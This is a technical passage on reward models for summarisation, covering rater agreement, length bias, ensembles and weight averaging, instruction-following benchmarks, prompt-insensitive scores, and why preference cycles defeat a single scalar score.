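Agreement also depends on how sure the rater was. The 9-point scale ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other, so 1 and 9 are probably both confident answers. The largest model agreed with the rater on 79.5% of comparisons marked 1, 58.9% of those marked 4, 58.1% of those marked 6 and 76.5% of those marked 9. On that reading of the scale, the reward model does best where raters found the choice easy and only a little better than chance where they were nearly indifferent. Huang and colleagues instead read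 1 as very low confidence and found the high agreement there puzzling.

### How well the score agrees with raters

An appendix to the 2020 paper compares the reward models with raters on pairs in which the same summariser wrote both summaries. This is a hard test because a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the better summariser. The last column shows how often raters preferred the longer summary.

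| Summaries compared | Two raters | 1.3B reward model and rater | 6.7B reward model and rater | Longer summary and rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B summariser trained by imitation | 68.6% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| Reddit, 6.7B summariser trained by imitation | 70.8% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, 6.7B summariser trained on feedback | 60.4% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 55.8% |
| News, 6.7B summariser trained by imitation | 66.9% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 62.4% |

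The larger reward model agreed with raters about as often as raters agreed with each other. It also agreed with the researchers about as often as the raters did. In the first row's comparisons, the rates were 78.0% for the model and 77.7% for the raters.

A reward model could do better than match the raters, however. Suppose again that every comparison has a right answer. Two raters who agree 68.6% of the time would each be right about 80% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with either of them about 80% of the time. The reward model's 70.8% would mean that it picks the right answer about 84% of the time, slightly more often than one rater does. This is possible because the model learns from many raters, whose careless errors partly cancel out.

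The same calculation helps to explain why the reward model's agreement with raters fell to 62.3% on summaries from the summariser trained on feedback. Raters also agreed with each other less often on those pairs, which would make each rater right about 73% of the time and the reward model right about 77% of the time. Most of the fall would then come from harder comparisons rather than a worse reward model, though this is only a rough guide because the raters' figure is uncertain. The two reward models also agreed with each other less often on these summaries, 71.4% of the time compared with 78.8% on summaries from the imitation-trained models. ROUGE's agreement with raters fell from about 57% to 50%.

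The result on news is less impressive than it first appears. The reward model had learned only from Reddit posts, and its 66.5% is almost the same as the raters' 66.9%. But always choosing the longer summary would have matched raters 62.4% of the time, so everything else the reward model had learned added only about four points. On Reddit posts summarised by the small imitation-trained model, it added about 16. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% as the smaller reward model's agreement on news, but the appendix gives 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length.)

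### Testing the score with altered summaries

An agreement rate does not show which features of a summary raise its score. To find out, Stiennon and colleagues changed summaries in known ways and checked whether the scores changed as they should. The figures below come from the paper's appendix, which covers more of the tests than the main text, and some differ slightly from the main text's figures.

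In the most natural test, raters made small edits to improve existing summaries. Other raters then chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which.

| Effect of the edit on length | Other raters preferred the edit | 1.3B model scored the edit higher | 6.7B model scored the edit higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
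| All edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

Overall, the larger model is within two points of the raters, mainly because about three quarters of the edits lengthened the summary, judging by the figures in the table. The model did as well as people on those edits but fell ten points behind on edits that shortened the summary. Making the model about five times larger hardly narrowed this gap. A reward model with this bias undervalues removing unnecessary words, which is most of what conciseness requires.

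Changing a few words can noticeably change the reward. When a rater changed "a guy" to "my ex" in a summary about pining for someone, the reward rose by 0.69, which corresponds to predicted odds of two to one that the edited version would be preferred. In another post, a woman shown a picture of a tarantula smashed the poster's phone. The summary said that the poster had lost a good friend, and a rater corrected this to a good phone. The reward fell by 0.64, although the correction made the summary more faithful. The researchers drew such examples at random from small edits that had moved the reward by more than 0.5, so the examples are not typical of small edits in general.

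In other tests, the researchers made pairs of summaries in which one should clearly be better. The table shows how often each reward model scored that summary higher.

| Intended better summary | Intended worse summary | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences in random order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
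| Title of the post | Title of another post from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Title of the post | Same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

The test with another post's title shows that the score depends on the source, because a title from the same forum is just as fluent and often on a similar subject. Swapping the roles in a summary, so that the wrong person left or lied, lowered the score almost every time. This is good evidence that the score depends on who did what, although a swapped summary can also sound odd in itself. It doesn't show whether the score would also fall for a plausible invented detail, which is a more common way for a summary to be unfaithful.

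The smaller model gave the higher score to the summary with "What should I do?" added about two thirds of the time, even though the posts came from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. Many of the relationship posts in the training data do ask for advice, and raters were meant to value a summary that serves the post's purpose, so a closing question would often have appeared in the better summary. The smaller model seems to have learned to reward the question itself, while the larger one was better at distinguishing the posts where it belonged.

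A larger model did not do better on every test. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored a title written twice above the same title written once in about 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Repeating a title adds nothing, so the larger model is plainly worse on this test, even though it agrees with raters more often overall. Raters rarely have to judge summaries with this kind of repetition, so their comparisons contain little to correct the error. The larger model also scored three random sentences above the reference summary more often, but this result is harder to interpret because some references are poor and the researchers report no human choices for these pairs.

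### Combining several reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much reward models differ when they learn from the same comparisons. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then turned each one into five reward models with further seeds. Average agreement with raters on the TL;DR test data was 65.8% for the smallest size, 69.3% for the middle one and 71.4% for the largest, and the 25 reward models of each size differed by about a point at most. But when two reward models of the same size, built from different language models, were each used to pick the best of 16 summaries, their picks differed more than half the time.

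One remedy is an ensemble, which scores each summary with several reward models and combines the results. If the ensemble cautiously takes the lowest score for each summary, the winner can depend on C(x), which the training data doesn't determine. Suppose the first model gives summaries A and B scores of 5 and 6, and the second gives them 1 and −1. The lower scores are 1 for A and −1 for B, so A wins. Subtracting 10 from both of the first model's scores leaves its loss unchanged, but the lower scores become −5 for A and −4 for B, so B wins. Averaging avoids this problem because the shift lowers both summaries' averages equally.

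Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the loss so that the lowest or median score across models would be usable. The penalty is proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. It pulls the two scores towards opposite values, such as 0.5 and −0.5, which gives the models a common zero for each source. Scores still can't be compared between sources, because a pair of excellent summaries and a pair of terrible ones would both centre on 0.

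With best-of-N on TL;DR, a single reward model of the largest size chose summaries that beat the same summariser's unselected output 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models built on the same language model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five built on different language models raised it to 90%. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of those models' errors. But a general language model not trained on the comparisons also favoured the ensembles.

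Ensembles help only where their members make different mistakes. In one five-member ensemble, every model tended to reward length, and summaries doubled in length after reinforcement learning against it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had reached a more hopeful conclusion, because cautious ways of combining scores prevented any visible over-optimisation in its best-of-N experiments. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that its preference labels were synthetic, so its reward models did not have to learn from human raters with their own biases.

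An ensemble of five also takes five times as much computation to score a summary. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores, which produces a single reward model. Averaging weights would normally ruin a neural network, but these models all start from the same pretrained language model and stay close enough for the average to remain accurate. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging also dilutes the effect of mistaken labels, because each model memorises different mistakes. A summariser trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Language models supplied the training labels and judged the comparison, so the result does not directly show what human readers would prefer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one language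 model with three linear layers, which needs less computation, performed about as well as three separate reward models.

Researchers still use the 2020 comparisons to test new ways of training reward models. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025), for example, creates extra training pairs as lists of numbers inside the model, which avoids writing and labelling new summaries. Such methods can make better use of the raters' choices, but if most raters share a preference, such as one for longer summaries, the reward model will still count it as part of what makes a summary good.

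## Scoring a summary against an instruction

The posts in the 2020 research all came with the same request, so the reward model only had to score each summary against its source. When the request is specific, such as "Summarize the information about Ford in a timeline", the model also has to score the summary against the request. A summary can be faithful, clear and complete but still be a bad answer, because it covers the wrong part of the source or takes the wrong form.

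*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) pairs 100 such requests with news articles in a test set called InstruSum. The Ford request goes with a BBC article about the decline of the company's engine plant in Bridgend, Wales. GPT-4 answered with a timeline with entries for 1977, when Ford chose Bridgend; 1980, when the plant opened with 1,400 workers; and September 2021, when planned production fell to 125,000 engines. The article gives the last date only as "September", so GPT-4 made up the year.

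Suppose the reader had instead asked, "In one sentence, why are the unions worried?" The table judges the same timeline against both requests.

| Demand | Ford timeline | One sentence on the unions | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Met | Partly met: only the production cut is relevant | No |
| Format | Met | Not met: a list, not a sentence | Partly |
| Length | No limit | Not met | Yes |
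| Nothing extra | Met | Not met: the reader did not ask about 1977 or 1980 | No |

Coverage and conciseness depend on the request, so the timeline does well on both under one instruction and badly under the other. Faithfulness usually depends only on the source, so the invented year is an error under both instructions. One exception is an InstruSum request to explain why there is no firm evidence of aliens, "under the assumption that they do exist". A good summary can then take their existence for granted, even though the article leaves it open.

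A reward model needs no new parts to score a summary against an instruction. The source and the instruction together form the x in r(x, y), and the model processes both before the summary. But each x has its own arbitrary zero point, so a timeline's scores under two instructions don't show which request it answers better. Comparing two summaries under the same instruction is more reliable. A reward model that takes account of the instruction should score a general overview above the timeline when the request is for an overview, and below it when the request is for a timeline.

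### Which demands a program can check

Length is the easiest demand to check. One InstruSum request asks for a summary in three sentences, and a short program can count them. Programs can also check many formats, though often only in part. Another request asks for public objections to a directive, with bullet points for each group's views. A program can find the bullet points, but it can't check whether each one covers a single group. Checking the topic, or whether the summary contains anything extra, requires understanding both the source and the request.

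Even when a program checks whether an answer follows instructions, someone has to decide how strict the check should be. The official checker for IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, has a strict and a loose version. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) generated six answers to each prompt. All six passed the strict check on 218 prompts and the loose check on 244.

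Developers can also ask a judge about each demand separately. *sui-1* (2026) describes a summariser that cites its sources and must follow 16 to 18 fixed rules about citations and structure, as well as the reader's instruction. For each of 225 test cases, a judge answered five yes-or-no questions, including one about the format and one about the reader's instruction. A summary with perfect citations that ignores the instruction would therefore pass the format check but fail the instruction check.

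### What raters valued in instructed summaries

Liu and Fabbri also led the 2022 study in which raters' opinions of summaries barely depended on the article. In the InstruSum paper, they and their colleagues argue that raters disagree partly because requests are general. Many different summaries are good answers to "summarise this article", and the request gives no criterion for choosing between them.

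The researchers chose BBC articles of about 1,000 to 1,200 words, detailed enough to make a specific request useful. They wrote most of the requests themselves, imitating what a reader might want to know. Four OpenAI models then summarised each article as requested. For a fifth summary, the "hybrid", the researchers corrected a model's summary with as few edits as possible.

Three crowd workers ranked the five summaries of each article on overall quality, missing information, irrelevant information and factual consistency. They judged the first three in relation to the request. The work was difficult. Each article took about half an hour, and only about 5% of the workers who took the qualification tests did well enough to take part, although all of them had approval rates of at least 99% on earlier tasks. In an earlier version of the task, workers rated summaries on a scale instead of ranking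 them, and agreement was low.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), both on the full rankings and after splitting each ranking into pairs.

| Quality | Agreement on full rankings | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Missing information | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Irrelevant information | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Factual consistency | 0.02 | 0.07 |

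Alpha measures agreement beyond chance, not the share of pairs on which raters agree. If there were no ties and either summary in a pair were equally likely to win, an alpha of 0.44 would mean that two raters chose the same summary about 72% of the time, which is also how often the 2020 raters agreed with each other. This comparison therefore does not show that specific requests make raters more consistent, though they may.

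Agreement on factual consistency was barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors were too rare for alpha, the agreement measure, to work well. When most summaries have no errors, workers would often agree even by chance, so a few disagreements bring alpha close to zero. The rarity of errors can only be part of the explanation, because 14% to 36% of summaries contained one, depending on the system. Many errors were also subtle, and some depended on how one read the article. The researchers checked the passages that workers had marked as wrong and found the annotations 88.4% accurate. They then used their own verified judgements for the results.

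In the next table, a summary gets 5 points minus one for every summary ranked above it, so higher is better in every column.

| System | Overall | Missing information | Irrelevant information | Factually consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 2.34 | 2.60 | 3.44 | 64% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2.90 | 3.47 | 2.96 | 80% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.24 | 3.70 | 3.71 | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 4.07 | 4.21 | 86% |
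| Hybrid | 3.87 | 3.95 | 4.36 | 86% |

These results are for models from 2022 and early 2023 and are now of historical interest, but they suggest that specific requests made the task harder. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which text-davinci-002 made factual errors in only 1% to 2% of ordinary news summaries, compared with 36% here. This is probably because specific requests require details that the source may not give. A timeline, for example, needs a date for every entry, but the Ford article gave only a month.

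Raters seem to have cared more about missing information than about irrelevant information. The overall ranking had an agreement of 0.61 with the ranking for missing information and 0.41 with the ranking for irrelevant information. For example, raters ranked gpt-3.5-turbo higher overall than text-davinci-002 because it left out less, although it included more irrelevant material. A reward model trained on such rankings would learn to penalise omissions more than irrelevant additions.

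### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

Because rating took so long, Liu and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the raters. They combined each of 11 models with up to four methods of judging, which produced 40 judges. The methods were giving a score, comparing two summaries, ranking all five, and using the probability the model assigns to certain words as the score. They then used two measures of how well each judge's rankings matched the raters'.

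To calculate system-level correlation, the researchers average each system's results over all 100 articles, rank the five systems, and compare that ranking with the raters'. For summary-level correlation, they compare the judge's ranking of the five summaries of each article with the raters' ranking, then average the 100 correlations. Both use Kendall's rank correlation, which, if there are no ties, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Five systems form ten pairs, so a correlation of 0.8 means that nine pairs are in the same order and one is reversed.

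The table gives the results for two versions of GPT-4 that compared summaries in pairs.

| Quality | March 2023 version, systems | March 2023 version, summaries | November 2023 version, systems | November 2023 version, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Missing information | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Irrelevant information | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

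The March version ranked all five systems in the same order as the raters, although its rankings of individual summaries were much less accurate. This is possible because mistakes on individual articles partly cancel out in the averages. Suppose system A writes the better summary for 80 of 100 articles, and a judge picks the better summary 65% of the time. The judge would choose A for about 59 articles: 52 of the 80 on which A is better and 7 of the 20 on which it is worse. It would have about a 96% chance of choosing A for more than half of the articles, and so ranking the systems correctly, despite getting about a third of the individual pairs wrong.

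Of the 40 judges, Liu and colleagues considered the strongest to be the March version making pairwise comparisons. Its agreement with people on individual pairs was 0.277, compared with 0.44 between the raters on the same measure. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, these figures correspond to agreement on about 64% and 72% of pairs. The November version had a higher summary-level correlation, so it would probably have agreed with people somewhat more often.

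The figure is low for several reasons. The raters' own disagreement limits how well any judge can do. The judge was also inconsistent. When the March version gave scores instead of comparing pairs, its rankings of individual summaries had a correlation of only 0.23 with those from its comparisons. The judge was also particularly poor at recognising irrelevant information, which matters more when the request is narrow.

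A reward model has to judge individual summaries well, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning both depend on comparing summaries of the same source. Liu and colleagues tested this by having judges pick the best of the five summaries for each article. GPT-4's picks scored up to 3.56 for overall quality, against 3.26 for random picks. Always taking the summary GPT-4 had written would have scored 3.97, so GPT-4 was better at writing these summaries than at choosing between them.

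### Length and irrelevant detail

The researchers also compared the people and the judge with a rule that always picks the longer summary. On overall quality, the rule's agreement was 0.112 with people and 0.304 with the judge, the March version of GPT-4. The judge's agreement with people was 0.277, so its choices were slightly closer to the rule's than to people's. An agreement of 0.112 means that people picked the longer summary in only about 56% of pairs, similar to the 54% to 57% for the 2020 Reddit summaries.

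This bias affected the researchers' attempt to rank more models automatically. GPT-4 rated the open Llama 2 models' instructed summaries above its own, but their summaries were also much longer. When the researchers compared summaries of similar length, none of the models had a clear advantage over GPT-4.

Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023) introduced riSum, a test set for measuring whether summaries follow instructions, in *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*. It has 300 pairs of a document and an instruction, with three answers to each pair. Three people rated each of the 900 answers. The researchers also developed judges that need no reference summary and found that they did about as well as measures that need high-quality references. Such judges are especially useful for instructed summaries, because each new instruction for the same document would otherwise need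 its own reference.

Researchers still use reference-based measures. *ReSUM* (2026), a system of several cooperating models that summarises texts in response to a query, uses ROUGE among other automatic measures. If the reference was written for the query, a summary on the wrong topic will share fewer words with the reference. But ROUGE can't distinguish irrelevant material from a useful point that the reference leaves out.

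Newer models still tend to add things the reader did not ask for. *InstructSum* (Nishida, Nishida and Saito, 2026) tested six families of language models on 3,309 types of instruction, with several instructions for each source. The models gave polite, helpful responses but included irrelevant information and failed to keep the summary concise. One cause may be that developers train assistants to be helpful across all kinds of conversation, where extra background is often welcome, whereas in a summary it takes up the reader's time and defeats part of the purpose.

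Recent judges do reasonably well on individual pairs in general chat. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rate each response to a prompt ten times, then averaged the ratings. The averages were tied for 36% of Sonnet's pairs and 27% of Haiku's. On the remaining pairs, Sonnet's ranking matched the human ratings 75% of the time and Haiku's 76%. Only one person rated each response, so even a perfect judge would not reach 100%. These figures can't be compared directly with the InstruSum results, which concern a different task and different raters.

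### A score can ignore the prompt

A reward model that receives an instruction may still give scores that don't depend on it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that ordinary training does little to prevent this. They studied general chat, where the prompt is whatever the assistant responds to. In summarisation, the prompt would be the source and the instruction together.

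The training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, and most pairs of responses appear with only one prompt in the training data. The reward model can therefore lower its loss by learning which kinds of response are usually preferred, such as longer ones, without learning whether they suit the prompt.

Mao and colleagues tested an existing reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two datasets used to train it. They kept each pair of responses but replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset. The differences in score between the paired responses stayed centred around their original values, even though the responses now had nothing to do with the prompt.

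To measure this effect, the researchers split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The prompt-free reward, r₂, depends only on the response y. The prompt-related reward, r₁, also depends on the prompt x. Since training concerns differences between scores, the method splits the score difference for a pair of responses in the same way:

Δr(x) = Δr₁(x) + Δr₂

It then looks for the value of Δr₂ that satisfies this condition:

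average over prompts of σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂) = 1/2

Here σ is again the logistic function. The condition means that, after removing the prompt-free part, the reward model favours neither response on average across prompts, and any remaining preference depends on the particular prompt. Prompts more likely to lead to these two responses get more weight in the average. A binary search finds Δr₂ without training another model.

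Suppose a general overview of the Ford article scores 3 points more than the timeline when the request is for an overview, and 1 point less when the request is for a timeline. If both requests count equally, the prompt-free difference Δr₂ is 1 point in the overview's favour, because σ(3 − 1) and σ(−1 − 1) average 1/2. The request then adds or subtracts 2 points. If the overview had scored 3 points more under both requests, the whole difference would be prompt-free.

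Mao and colleagues use Δr₂ to choose which comparisons to train on at each step. They prefer comparisons in which the prompt-free part does not already strongly favour the chosen response, and put most of the others back for later. If the reward model has started to reward length, for example, it then trains on more comparisons in which the shorter response won.

They tried the method on two altered versions of a dataset of Reddit questions and replies. In the first, the chosen response was longer in 80% of comparisons. A reward model trained on it in the ordinary way averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. Selecting comparisons by their prompt-free part raised the average to 55.8%.

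The second experiment tested whether the model could learn to use an instruction. For half of the data, the researchers added a copy of each comparison with the preference reversed and a length instruction in the prompt. If the response originally chosen was the longer one, the instruction was to make the response "as short as possible", and the shorter response became the preferred one. Otherwise, the instruction was to make the response as long as possible. A reward model that used the instruction could learn from both the originals and the copies.

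Ordinary training instead made the model prefer the responses people had originally rejected, regardless of the prompt. That model scored 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for one trained only on the original comparisons. A model trained with the new method scored 51.6%, which avoided nearly all of the drop. However, guessing would score 50%, and all of these reward models were small, at about a billion parameters. Their averages are too close to chance to show much about how well the method works in practice.

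Results with larger models are more convincing. On 300,000 ordinary comparisons, the method raised the RewardBench score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 72% to 82%. The researchers acknowledge that adding the two parts may not suit every reward model or dataset, so they use the split to select training data rather than using the prompt-related part alone as a score.

### Tests that replace the prompt

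Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested more reward models by scoring the same response under different prompts. They mainly wanted to choose good responses from a large pool covering many prompts, but this also required checking whether scores depend on the prompt. The table gives the range for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with falls in score measured in standard deviations of each model's original scores.

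| Replacement prompt | Original prompt scored higher | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 88% to 99% | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| A question from a different domain | 97% to 99% | 1.2 to about 3.4 |
| A broader question that includes the original | about 90% to 95% | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| A narrower question that is part of the original | 69% to 79% | 0.7 to 1.3 |

In the first row, the original prompt had to score higher than all four replacements, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. The six reward models' scores clearly depend on the prompt.

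Scores for one response under different prompts are not directly comparable, because each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers scored a fixed, generic reply that thanked the user for the question and promised to help. This reply scored higher under the original prompt than under four random prompts only 19% to 21% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Differences in zero point therefore do not explain the high figures in the first row.

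The last two rows are the most relevant to summaries. A response to the original question leaves something out if the question becomes broader, and contains something extra if it becomes narrower. The reward models lowered the score more consistently when the question became broader, which fits the InstruSum finding that irrelevant information is harder to judge than missing information. But the average fall was at least as large for narrower questions, so the models do sometimes penalise extra material heavily. There may also be little reason to lower the score of a full answer if it is still a good response to the narrower question.

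Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also compared reward model scores between responses to the same prompt, which removes the arbitrary zero point. On the HelpSteer dataset, they estimated that with the correct prompt, a response that people rated one standard deviation higher scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. With random prompts, the estimates ranged from −0.22 to 0.26 and were negative for three of the six models.

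A negative figure can make sense, because a thorough answer to one question may be more obviously wrong for another than a vague answer would be. QRM-Llama3-8B kept the same score differences when the prompt changed, but these results do not support the claim that reward models generally do. On HelpSteer2, a related dataset, all six figures stayed positive with random prompts, ranging from 0.06 to 0.23. So how far a score ignores the prompt depends on both the reward model and the data.

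All of these prompt-replacement tests used general chat. *Poolwise* includes summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, but it gave the reward models the same instruction for every article, so that part of the study does not show whether the score depends on the instruction.

### Training a score to fit the prompt

Another approach is to reward responses from which the prompt can be inferred. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a response that addresses a request contains enough information to reconstruct what the request was about. Flattery and padding contain little of this information.

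The method represents each prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, and each response by the 192 strongest of a large set of features. A linear model, the decoder, learns to predict the prompt's embedding from the response's features. Its training data contain four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Anything the four responses share probably comes from the prompt, while differences in style tend to cancel out. The semantic alignment score, s, is the squared error of the decoder's prediction, so a lower score means the response fits the prompt better.

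The reward model then trains with a modified Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ([r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)] + k · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

The constant k sets the strength of the extra term. If the chosen response fits the prompt better than the other response, the extra term is negative, which increases the loss and makes the reward model learn more from that comparison. For example, if the reward model already scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the slope of the loss is 0.27 in ordinary training. An extra term of −1 raises the slope to 0.50, while an extra term of +1, for a chosen response that fits the prompt less well, lowers it to 0.12.

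Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 responses about everyday requests, mathematics and safety. A language model rewrote each response to be either longer or more flattering, and the decoder scored the original better 87.7% of the time. But when it compared responses that people had chosen with those they had rejected, it scored the chosen one better only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers see this as a sign that the decoder measures something human preferences do not already capture. It is also a reason for caution, because their case for the method depends on chosen responses usually fitting the prompt better than rejected ones. In the reward model's 70,000 training comparisons, the chosen responses fit only slightly better.

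The method raised the RewardBench score of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 83.2% to 86.8%. Scores rose on difficult chat questions and reasoning but fell slightly on easy chat and safety. The method has particular trouble with safety prompts because a correct refusal can look off-topic. To reduce this problem, the researchers turn off the extra term when the chosen response fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one.

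They also rewrote helpful responses to separate length from relevance. When two versions had the same content but different lengths, the ordinary reward model's preferences split about 25% to 75%, while the new model's split 48% to 52%. When both versions were long but one drifted slightly off topic, the ordinary model preferred the relevant version 50% of the time and the new model 64% of the time, so the new model still fails to penalise many irrelevant additions. The method also does not check facts, so a wrong answer on the right topic can fit the prompt well.

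Lu and colleagues, like Mao and colleagues, did not test their method on summaries, where it may work less well. In InstruSum, the average article has 1,193 tokens and the average request has 15, so the request makes up only about 1% of the prompt. An embedding of the whole prompt might mostly represent the article. If so, the decoder would favour any summary of the right article, including a general overview when the reader had asked for a timeline about Ford. Having the decoder reconstruct only the instruction might help.

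Mao and colleagues' method would also need data with several instructions per article to measure how much the instruction matters. Its average gives more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced both responses, and for two summaries of the same article, these are almost all prompts containing that article. If the dataset has only one instruction per article, the method has almost no other prompts to compare it with and would count nearly the whole score difference as prompt-free.

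The same kind of data would allow a simple test of existing reward models. Researchers could write two good summaries of one article, each following a different instruction, and check whether the reward model ranks them in the opposite order when the instruction changes. Since the article stays the same, the model can't pass just by matching a summary to its article. Nishida and colleagues' test set could provide the articles and instructions, since it already has several instructions for each source.

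## What one number cannot record about a summary

A single number can represent any consistent ranking of summaries. If the worst summary gets 0, the next worst 1 and so on, the numbers reproduce the ranking. This works even for a strict rule such as "no invented facts, whatever the coverage". If raters mark faithfulness and coverage in whole points from 1 to 7, the score 10 × faithfulness + coverage puts every more faithful summary above every less faithful one and uses coverage only to break ties. Problems arise when the judgements behind the number do not form a consistent ranking, or when several different rules would explain them equally well.

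Suppose a score must be higher for summary A than for summary B whenever most people prefer A to B. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no vote is tied, such a score exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The Bradley–Terry model also requires the difference between two scores to match the size of the majority. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model must predict that 88% prefer A to C. If only 60% do, the ranking is still A, B, C, without a cycle, but no three scores give all three percentages. When raters compare every pair equally often, training settles on predictions of 61%, 61% and 72%, each about 12 points off. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points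 out that this error remains even if the reward model retains every relevant detail of the text, so a larger model would not remove it.

### When raters weigh qualities differently

Suppose summary A invents a detail but covers most of the source, while summary B is entirely faithful but leaves a lot out. The table shows their scores under two sets of weights.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Coverage | Faithfulness 0.7, coverage 0.3 | Faithfulness 0.3, coverage 0.7 |
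|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

If four of seven raters care more about coverage and three care more about faithfulness, A wins by 4 votes to 3. The vote and the best-fitting score difference of 0.29 are both the same as for the wedding-dress summaries.

Suppose instead that all seven raters have the same weights and find the two summaries almost equally good, so each picks A with a probability of 4/7. The expected vote is still 4 to 3, and the best-fitting difference in score is still 0.29. But here it hardly matters which summary a reader gets, whereas in the first case everyone has a clear favourite, and a developer might do better to offer two kinds of summary.

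Asking the same people again would help to separate raters with firm priorities, who would keep choosing the same summary, from nearly indifferent raters, who would often switch. But the reward model does not receive the rater's identity, and most pairs in the 2020 data had only one rater.

A few pairs of summaries had many more votes than most. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example in which 22 votes compare two summaries of a post by someone planning a road trip across the US. One summary asks whether to revisit places from childhood or go somewhere new. The other asks the same question and adds one about the best route. The raters split 11 to 11, so the best-fitting difference between the two scores is 0, the same as for two identical summaries. The votes alone don't show whether half the raters wanted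 the extra question and half wanted it gone, or whether nobody much cared.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that three-way preferences are necessary when raters differ in ways the data do not record. Comparisons between pairs can miss such differences. Suppose half of the raters rank three summaries A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. If each rater compares only one pair, the data look the same in both cases. Having each rater rank all three would distinguish them, because B is always in the middle in the first case and A in the second.

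### Preferences that form a cycle

A rater can also follow a sensible rule that no score can reproduce, such as comparing two summaries on three qualities and preferring the one that wins on at least two.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Y | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Suppose summary X beats summary Y on faithfulness and conciseness, Y beats summary Z on faithfulness and coverage, and Z beats X on coverage and conciseness. A single score that favoured the winner on two of the three criteria in each pair would have to rank X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, which is impossible.

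If the training data contain all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when X, Y and Z have the same score. The reward model then predicts a 50% chance for each choice, although this rater always chooses the same summary from a given pair. If the data contain only the comparisons of X with Y and Y with Z, the model can fit them perfectly by ranking the summaries X, Y, Z, but it will confidently predict that the rater chooses X over Z, when the rater actually chooses Z.

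In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) studied a model based on this kind of majority vote. They showed that three dimensions are enough to produce cycles of any length and strength. They also proved that a model that allows cycles can't have a concave log-likelihood, which would guarantee that training doesn't get stuck at a poor solution. Losing that guarantee is a real drawback for simple statistical models, but reward models are neural networks and lack it anyway.

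Cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters judge summaries X, Y and Z, and each cares about a different one of the three qualities. Each rater has a clear ranking, but two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory.

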